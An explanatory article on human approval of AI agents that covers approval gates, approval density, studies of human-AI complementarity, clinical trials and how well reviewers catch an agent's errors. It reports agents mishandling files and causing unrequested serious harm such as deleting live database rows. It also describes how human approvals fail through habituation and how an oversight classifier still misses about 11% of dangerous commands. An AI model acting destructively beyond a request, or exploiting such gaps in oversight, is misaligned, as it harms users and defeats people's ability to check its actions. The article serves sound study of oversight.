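# Human approval of AI agents: whether it should be permanent, and how much each industry needs

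## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing records. A wrong action can lose money, expose private data or injure someone, so organisations often make agents wait for a person's approval before certain steps. Engineers call this keeping a "human in the loop". Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether the practice should be permanent or only a stage on the way to full automation. They also disagree about how many of an agent's actions should need approval, particularly in fields such as healthcare and law, where a mistake can do lasting damage.

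The word "agent" has no settled definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its 2026 guidelines, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent's parts: a language model that chooses the next step, tools that let it act on other systems, and written instructions that set its task and limits. A simple chatbot falls outside OpenAI's definition because its model does not control a sequence of work.

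### A refund, from proposal to payment

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles complaints, and a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The agent's language model reads the message, then calls one tool to look up the order and another to read the shop's refund policy. So far nothing outside the agent has changed. Next the model proposes to call the refund tool, with the order number and amount filled in.

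The shop's developer has marked that tool as needing approval. This creates an approval gate, a point where the agent must stop until a person accepts or rejects its proposed action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's software for building agents. The program records an interruption and saves the state of the task instead of running the tool. The shop's own software then shows the pending refund to an employee. If she approves it, the same run resumes from the saved state and the tool issues the refund. If she rejects it, the run resumes without the refund, and the agent might ask the customer for a photograph of the damage. The decision can come seconds or days later because the software can store the saved state.

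The model still decides that a refund is called for, but the refund goes through only if the employee approves it. To choose which tools need human approval, OpenAI advises developers to rate each one as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it only reads data or also changes it, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

### In, on and out of the loop

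The phrase "human in the loop" comes from several fields, which may be why people use it to describe such different roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where a person's corrections are used for further training.

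Baum and Laux (2026) offer a sharper test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, where a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces its result by default, but she can prevent, change or override it. An older scale of automation puts the two at neighbouring levels. At one, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. When the shop's employee goes to lunch, the refund waits for her return under an approval rule, but under a veto rule the customer gets the money while she is out.

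People are out of the loop when they cannot step in while an agent works. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, reports that Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. It also describes six business platforms, including products from Google, Microsoft and IBM, where agents often start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and carry out the task without human involvement.

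A single agent can work under all of these arrangements. The shop might require approval for refunds, let an employee watch and interrupt outgoing messages, and leave order lookups alone. It is therefore useful to ask whether a human is in the loop only about a particular action. The choice of arrangement also depends only partly on how capable the agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) and treats the level as the developer's decision, so a developer can require even a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action.

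People approve an action before it takes effect and audit it afterward. Baum and Laux point out that the time elapsed does not determine which one a reviewer is doing. An employee who reads the day's list of refunds in the evening is approving them if the shop holds them until she has read it, and auditing them if they have already gone out. In an audit, she can no longer prevent the kettle refund, but she can tighten the rules for tomorrow. People can also set limits in advance, such as barring refunds above $200, and revise them as they see how the agent behaves.

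### Counting approvals and audits

Two ratios describe how much of an agent's work people check. Approval density is the share of an agent's actions that need a person's approval before they take effect. This is a working definition, not an industry standard. The audit rate is the share that a person checks afterward. Suppose the shop's agent takes 200 actions in a day. Refunds need approval, and at closing time an employee reads a sample of everything else.

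| Action | Number | Approved before | Audited after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order or policy | 150 | 0 | 10 |
| Send a message to a customer | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Pay a refund | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 20 | 30 |

The approval density is 20/200, or 10%, and the audit rate is 30/200, or 15%. No one looked at the other 150 actions. If each approval takes two minutes, approving the refunds takes 40 minutes of an employee's day. Approving all 200 actions would take six hours and forty minutes, which is the practical reason IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent workflow unworkable at scale.

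The result depends heavily on what counts as an action. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents for molecular research, proposes a similar ratio, the number of mandatory human gates divided by the number of consequential decisions. Lookups are hardly consequential, and excluding them cuts the shop's total from 200 actions to 50, which raises the result for the same day from 10% to 40%.

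Standing permissions complicate the count further. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, in which a user's approval of file edits lasts for the whole session. If the agent makes 40 edits in a session, only the first waits for approval, so the approval density for edits is 2.5%. The ratio also doesn't measure risk. A gate on 20 lookups would give the shop the same 10% as a gate on 20 refunds, but it wouldn't protect any of the money.

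### Approving, stopping and answering for the result

"Oversight" can mean approving single actions, being able to stop or redirect the agent, or answering for what the agent did. In the shop, different people could do these jobs. A clerk approves refunds, an engineer can switch the agent off or lower its refund limit, and the head of customer service has to explain to customers and the owner why money went to the wrong place.

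Approving actions one at a time helps catch errors that are visible in a single proposal, such as a $600 refund for a $60 kettle. It works less well for errors that only show up across many proposals. If the agent keeps refunding orders that the telephone staff have already refunded, each proposal may look correct by itself, and the clerk may approve dozens of them. Approval can also become a formality. Baum and Laux argue that someone who has to click "approve" every time, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but not overseeing anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that when approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings indicate.

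*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists what a person needs in order to stop an agent: authority, relevant skill, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation. A suitable intervention must also be available at that moment, and its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks. An engineer who receives an alert but lacks permission to disable the agent's refund tool cannot effectively stop the agent. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone whom the organisation has prepared and placed to monitor and intervene, so that she substantially reduces the risks. She does not have to be involved in every decision.

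Accountability for the result concerns people and institutions more than software. IMDA holds that the organisations and humans who deploy agents remain accountable for what those agents decide and do. In its example, agents at the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore draft sections of internal reports. Subject specialists review and approve the drafts, while a separate "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use of the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a condition for such accountability called tracing, which requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. If nobody meets that condition, the organisation can still name a responsible person, but that person will take the blame for something they could not have changed.

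The case for permanent oversight depends on which of these a person has in mind. The shop could remove every approval gate and still let the engineer halt the agent and hold the manager responsible for the refunds. Evidence that clerks approve carelessly is a reason not to rely on gates, but it doesn't settle whether someone should be able to shut the agent down. A person can also believe that humans must always be responsible for refunds without believing that a human must approve each one. Some legal duties of oversight concern whether a person takes part in the decision, and others concern whether she can intervene.

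### How people oversee agents in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, provides figures on what users do. Anthropic's researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service other companies use to build Claude into their own products. A tool call is one use of one tool, roughly a single action. Because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the traffic themselves, they had Claude judge from context how risky each call was, how independently the agent was working, whether a safeguard applied, whether a human took part and whether the action was reversible.

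By this grading, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

The 73% is an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's grading by hand, its findings of no human involvement were nearly always correct, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The figure also doesn't measure approval density, because it counts any form of human involvement. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more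 freedom, may bring more of the complex tasks.

The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's own programming agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts work to when it stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

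Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method, with newcomers approving each step and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, users move from being gates to being switches. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, as the company acknowledges. The data also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from casual ones from the start. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Measuring how many errors people catch requires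 experiments, such as one with 1,053 testers.

The agent also stopped to consult the user, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Stopping to consult the user is a form of escalation, in which the agent passes a particular case or action to a person, and it depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Anthropic concludes from these findings that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells these agents, and its study did not compare the harm done with and without approvals.

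The figures are of little use for medicine or law, because software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls and no other field exceeded a few percentage points. If legal work accounted for 1% of calls, the overall 73% would differ by at most one point between humans being involved in all of that work and none of it. The 0.8% for irreversible actions has the same weakness. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, so the average could stay low even if a large share of an agent's actions in a hospital were irreversible. The researchers also could not see later checks, such as a doctor reading a draft after the agent had finished.

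Programmers' habits may not carry over to other professions. A programmer can run the code, compare it with the previous version and review it before release. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, which could slow how quickly trust grows in those fields. Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, also concerns a coding tool.

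## Does a person working with an AI do better than the AI alone?

Anthropic's figures measure how often people take part in an agent's work, but not whether they improve it. A common argument for keeping people involved is that people and AI make different mistakes, so the two together should do better than either alone. Researchers call that outcome complementarity, or synergy. An organisation that achieves it loses accuracy if it drops its reviewers. Otherwise, the organisation needs another reason to keep them, such as accountability.

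### Beating the person and beating the AI

Suppose a clerk judges 80% of refund claims correctly alone, the shop's AI judges 90% correctly alone, and the clerk gets 86% right when she sees the AI's answer first. The AI has raised the clerk's accuracy by six points, but the shop would get more claims right by using the AI alone. Researchers call an improvement over the person alone "augmentation". "Complementarity" is harder to achieve because the pair has to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone, which here means getting more than 90% right.

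Experiments measure performance in different units, such as percentages, minutes or essay grades. To pool the results, researchers in this field convert each one into an effect size, usually Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. If unassisted doctors average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and assisted doctors average 75, g is about 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted doctor would outscore about 69% of the unassisted ones. A negative g means that the person and the AI together did worse than whatever the researchers compared them with.

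### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07).

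That second average combines opposite results. The combination beat both the person and the AI when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = -0.54). Both patterns appear in one study in the collection, which used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for two tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

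In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. That would explain the split, but they did not test it. They also found losses in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = -0.27) and a gain in tasks where people created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

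Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers released a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative systems. AI agents carried out nearly every stage of the review. They began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, then followed citations to and from each qualifying paper, which produced 15,495 records. One agent read the abstracts and kept 2,403. Another looked for the full papers and kept 420, all peer-reviewed experiments that also reported how people did without AI. The agents repeat the process on a schedule, so the estimates change as new studies appear.

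In the October run, people with AI did better than people alone (average g = 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes). Only 171 of those effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. Among those, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.35, interval -0.52 to -0.18). This interval overlaps the one from 2024, so the lower figure is only weak evidence that teams have become worse. The result does show that the loss persisted with generative AI, in an almost entirely new set of studies.

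The estimate of -0.35 comes from 54 experiments, and it shrinks to -0.20 without the eight outliers. The agents may also have made mistakes. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it rechecked. The researchers did the human checks themselves, and those checks were equally small.

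The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pair. Researchers identify whether the person or the AI is better alone after seeing the scores, so a lucky score raises the standard the pair has to beat, whereas a manager has to choose beforehand. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make the related point that complementarity can be measured only once the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about the patient in front of her.

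The *AutoAnalysis* finding most relevant to approval gates is that pairs came closer to complementarity when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). A clerk who rechecks every refund the agent proposes repeats its work, so this finding supports giving people the parts they do better. The evidence is tentative because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, and their average gain was indistinguishable from zero.

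### When overruling the AI pays off

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out when a person and an AI together beat the AI alone. If the pair keeps every answer that both agree on, its answers differ from the AI's only where the person overrules the AI. The pair therefore beats the AI exactly when the person is right in more than half of those cases. By the same reasoning, the pair beats the person alone only if the AI is usually right when she adopts its answer over her own.

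They checked the condition against seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then made a final diagnosis. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own answer 440 times when the AI disagreed. They were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, and their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI. In a study of colonoscopy videos, endoscopists who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Their final accuracy was 80%, higher than both the AI's accuracy (73%) and their own unaided accuracy (77%).

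Three of the seven studies showed complementarity. In all three, clinicians working alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, and in the other four the AI was more accurate. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same split. This is evidence against the idea that people will keep adding accuracy as AI improves, because a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake.

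### How shared information narrows the room for teamwork

A person helps an AI most when they have information it lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both examine the patient using separate evidence and both flag the disease, the chance is 83%.

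If a person and an AI relied on the same X-ray, their agreement means much less than if they had used separate evidence. People tend to overlook this and treat the AI's answer as an independent second opinion, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues model this mistake. In their model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging many small clues. The precision of an estimate (one divided by its variance) rises with the number of clues. The overlap, s, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

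If the person's precision is h, the AI's is m, and the precision of what both knew beforehand is b, then the expected squared error is 1/(b + h) for the person alone and 1/(b + m) for the AI alone. For a person who uses the AI's estimate but counts the shared clues twice, the expected squared error is 1/T + 2sm/T², where T = b + h + m and s is the fraction of the AI's precision that comes from shared clues. The first term is the error the pair would have if the two estimates were independent, and the second is the error added by the overlap.

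Comparing these errors gives two thresholds for m. The AI starts to help the person once m exceeds (b + h)(2s - 1), and it does better alone than the pair does once 1/(b + m) falls below the pair's error. If b and h both equal 1, the first threshold is 4s - 2 and the second is (1 - 2s + √(4s² + 12s + 1))/(4s). If the first threshold is negative, even a weak AI helps.

| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | AI starts to help above | AI does better alone above |
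|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 3.11 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The person's precision is 1 throughout the table. At 20% overlap, the pair is the best choice until the AI is about three times as precise as the person. At 60% overlap, an AI less than 0.4 times as precise as the person makes her do worse, and one more than 1.21 times as precise does better alone. The two thresholds meet at 75% overlap. Above that, the pair is never the best choice, and an organisation does best with whichever of the two is more precise.

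The model therefore predicts that the AI alone will eventually do better than a person working with it, if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. This prediction depends on the double counting. A person who combined the two estimates perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, so training or better interfaces could postpone the second threshold. But even that person would add nothing if the AI had all of their clues. In this model, the accuracy case for keeping a doctor in the loop depends on information that she can get and the AI can't, such as how a patient looks and moves. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided that the AI draws on the same sources, so a new sensor or set of records could change the overlap. They leave measuring it in real workplaces to later research.

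### Letting a second person settle disagreements

One way to avoid double counting is to hide the AI's answer from the person until she has given her own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose a team is answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous. Each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right with probability a, and all of their errors are independent. The team can reach the right answer in three ways.

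| Route to the right answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | 0.8a |
| First person right, AI wrong, second person right | 0.8 × (1 - a) × 0.8 = 0.64 - 0.64a |
| First person wrong, AI right, second person right | 0.2 × a × 0.8 = 0.16a |

The three probabilities add up to 0.32a + 0.64, the chance that the team is right. The team is more accurate than the AI alone if a is below 0.64/0.68, or about 94.1%, and less accurate if a is above it. When the AI is right 90% of the time, for example, the team is right 92.8% of the time, but when the AI is right 97% of the time, the team is right only 95.0% of the time.

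The team rejects the AI's answer only when both people do. In 1,000 cases with the 90% AI, they reject its answer correctly 64 times and wrongly 36 times, a net gain of 28. With the 97% AI, they reject it correctly about 19 times and wrongly about 39 times. The people judge answers as well as before, but the AI now makes so few errors that a joint rejection is usually a mistake.

With a better second person, the team can beat a much more accurate AI. If she is right 95% of the time and the first person is still right 80% of the time, the team's accuracy is 0.23a + 0.76, which is higher than the AI's if the AI is right less than about 98.7% of the time. An organisation with a few excellent specialists would therefore do well to save them for disagreements, as Berger and colleagues also recommend.

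With the 90% AI, the first person and the AI disagree in 26% of cases, so 1,000 cases take 1,260 human judgements, or 45 for each additional right answer. A hospital might gladly make 45 judgements to catch a cancer, but a shop would not do so for a $60 refund. Ferrario and colleagues criticise the usual definition of complementarity because it counts any gain as a success, however small or expensive.

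Berger and colleagues tested the procedure by recombining about 41,800 existing judgements from 1,229 people, in ten datasets that included skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos and rearrest predictions. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. Most of the advantage came from cases in which the first person was wrong and the AI was right. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of these cases, whereas people who received its advice after making their own judgement adopted it in 34%.

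This result compares two ways of using people and doesn't show that either beats the AI. In datasets where advised people had done worse than the AI, the new procedure reduced the gap. The errors were also not independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% in the worked example, presumably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. If the example used the measured rates of 71% and 47%, with an AI that is 90% accurate, the team's accuracy would fall from 92.8% to 88.5%, below the AI's accuracy alone. The measured rates come from groups with a different mix of skills, so 88.5% is only an illustration, but the drop shows how much the team's advantage depends on independent errors.

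Combining answers that a person and an AI produced separately doesn't help much when one of them is far stronger. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a forecasting tournament about new business ventures, combining the best human forecaster with the best language model was no better than using the model alone, and no other human-model pairing produced a gain.

### Doctors working with language models

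*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known medical trial on this question. In late 2023, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and the researchers estimated that it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't use it.

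Both the model and the doctors' habits are out of date. More than a quarter of the participants had never used a language model or had used one only once. The 16-point advantage is also imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 30, because it comes from three runs of the model. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors wrote poor prompts, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial didn't test this or any other explanation.

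Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used similar methods in a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, to test a better way for doctors and AI to work together. They customised GPT-4 to make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's and comment on where they differed. Among the 70 doctors who took part, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, while those who gave their own opinion first scored 75% unaided and 82% after consulting the AI. The AI alone scored highest, at 87% in the paper's results section and 90% in its abstract, although the difference from the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. The better design therefore seems to have given doctors most of the benefit that those in the first trial had missed, but they still did not outperform the AI alone.

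Newer studies often report large gains over unaided work. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Senior doctors improved from 59% to 83%, and less senior ones from 42% to 69%. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the same cases twice.

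These gains are evidence of augmentation. The most direct recent evidence on complementarity is *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026), which reanalyses 8,723 judgements by clinicians in six settings. In every setting, assisted clinicians did better than unassisted ones but worse than the model alone. For melanoma, they were 8.4 points above the unassisted clinicians and 2.1 points below the model. The 2.1-point gap is small and could be partly chance, but the direction was the same in all six settings.

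### Work that the experiments leave out

All these studies need a score for the AI alone, so they exclude any task an AI can't attempt without a person. They also tend to use short tasks with an answer key. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from choosing among fixed options, and only about 10% from creating something. An agent that spends a week preparing a merger or rewriting a hospital's booking software does a very different kind of work.

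There are signs that people contribute more there. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* cites a programming benchmark in which the agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 19% and the two together 31%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison on AI research tasks in which the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Agents have since learned to handle much longer tasks, so these figures are a poor guide to how long a task must be today before humans overtake them. They still show that a result from a one-hour experiment may not hold for a week's work.

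"AI alone" is also misleading when people have prepared the task. In the 50-doctor trial, clinicians had examined the patients, chosen the relevant findings and summarised them, and a researcher had refined the prompt. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a doctor. Ordinary users do similar work during a long exchange. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) notes that they pick tasks that suit the AI, correct its output, solve parts of the problem themselves and steer the rest.

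Sometimes the person's contribution is to decide what the goal is. Suppose a shop owner has to decide whether to give a loyal customer a refund for a kettle he admits he dropped. An AI can predict how the customer will react and what the refund will cost, but nobody can score its answer as right or wrong until the owner decides how much she values his loyalty. In an experiment with an answer key, the researchers have decided what counts as a right answer before anyone takes part.

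## How well do people catch an agent's errors when they approve its actions?

An approval gate prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects the agent's wrong actions. The detection rate is the probability that a reviewer stops a wrong action. If the shop's agent proposes ten wrong refunds and the clerk stops eight, her detection rate is 80%, and the other two are paid with her approval. Reviewers in experiments have often done much worse than that, and some researchers argue that approving actions makes people worse at reviewing them.

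### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment where permission prompts asked them to approve commands. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. No dangerous command ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

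Only 143 testers rejected the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. Anthropic compared the testers with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier model, rather than the user, checks each tool call and allows or blocks it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had rejected.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
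|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain might be larger if the classifier handled the routine prompts and people saw only a few.

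The testers' rejection rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit would explain the decline, but so might a difference between testers, since people who rush through prompts reach the fiftieth sooner.

Blocking every action would catch every error, so a high detection rate should be read alongside the number of safe actions blocked. Anthropic doesn't report that number for this experiment. It does say that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one block, but it doesn't separate justified blocks from false alarms.

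Auto mode still leaves some decisions to people. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans in August 2026, but it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

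Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the company's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests don't make people behave safely. But he notes that the classifier missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to attacks.

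### What Claude Code users approve and reject

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do read and disagree when the question is what the agent should do overall. The 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors, however, since they may reject a sound plan simply because they prefer another approach.

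By June 2026, 62% of users had also switched off some or all approval prompts, either by using a mode that bypasses permissions or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions that operate a computer directly). A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar behaviour in 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script named "setup" looks routine whatever the script contains. The study covers only reports of mishandled files, so it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

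*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep a project moving, and not because they trust the agent more. An organisation that looks only at its approval records could easily mistake these approvals for growing trust.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

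This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if it were no safer.

### From shell commands to patients and contracts

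The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how well a doctor or lawyer would catch an agent's errors. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted someone's files. A doctor usually knows something about the patient, and she has more reason to read carefully because she can face a complaint or a lawsuit. She may also spend several minutes on a decision that a programmer would make in seconds.

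Errors in professional work could also be harder to catch than the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous from their text alone. A wrong drug dose can look normal until someone checks the patient's kidney function, and a reviewer may overlook a missing contract clause because there is no wrong text to see.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites evidence from closer to medical practice. At 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. The clinicians therefore kept out 48, or about 42%, which is three times the testers' rate. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days and no serious adverse events related to the AI, so an error that reaches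 the record doesn't necessarily injure anyone.

### Repetition and rare errors

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something repeated. A clerk reads her first refund request in full, but by the fiftieth she may click to approve as soon as she recognises the layout. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this explanation. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report the same tendency in hospitals, where clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, and doctors respond less to an AI's prompts over a series of colonoscopies. Although the hospital staff ignore warnings and the clerk grants requests, they have all stopped treating each message as new information.

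Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare, even if the reviewer is rested. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 20 refunds a day and one in 500 is wrong. The clerk will see a wrong refund about once every 25 working days. On the other days, the result is the same whether she reads the refunds carefully or just clicks approve. She gets almost no practice at recognising errors or feedback when she misses one.

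*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, cites vigilance experiments from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concludes that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. She adds that requiring the operator to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

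### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Unlike habituation, it can affect the first case a person sees. In a 2023 study, a University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour tested it with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Malcom and Smith describe the results in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their baseline accuracy was about 73%.

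A reasonably accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points compared with no AI. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. By these figures, clinicians would do better without AI if more than about a fifth of its predictions came from such biased models.

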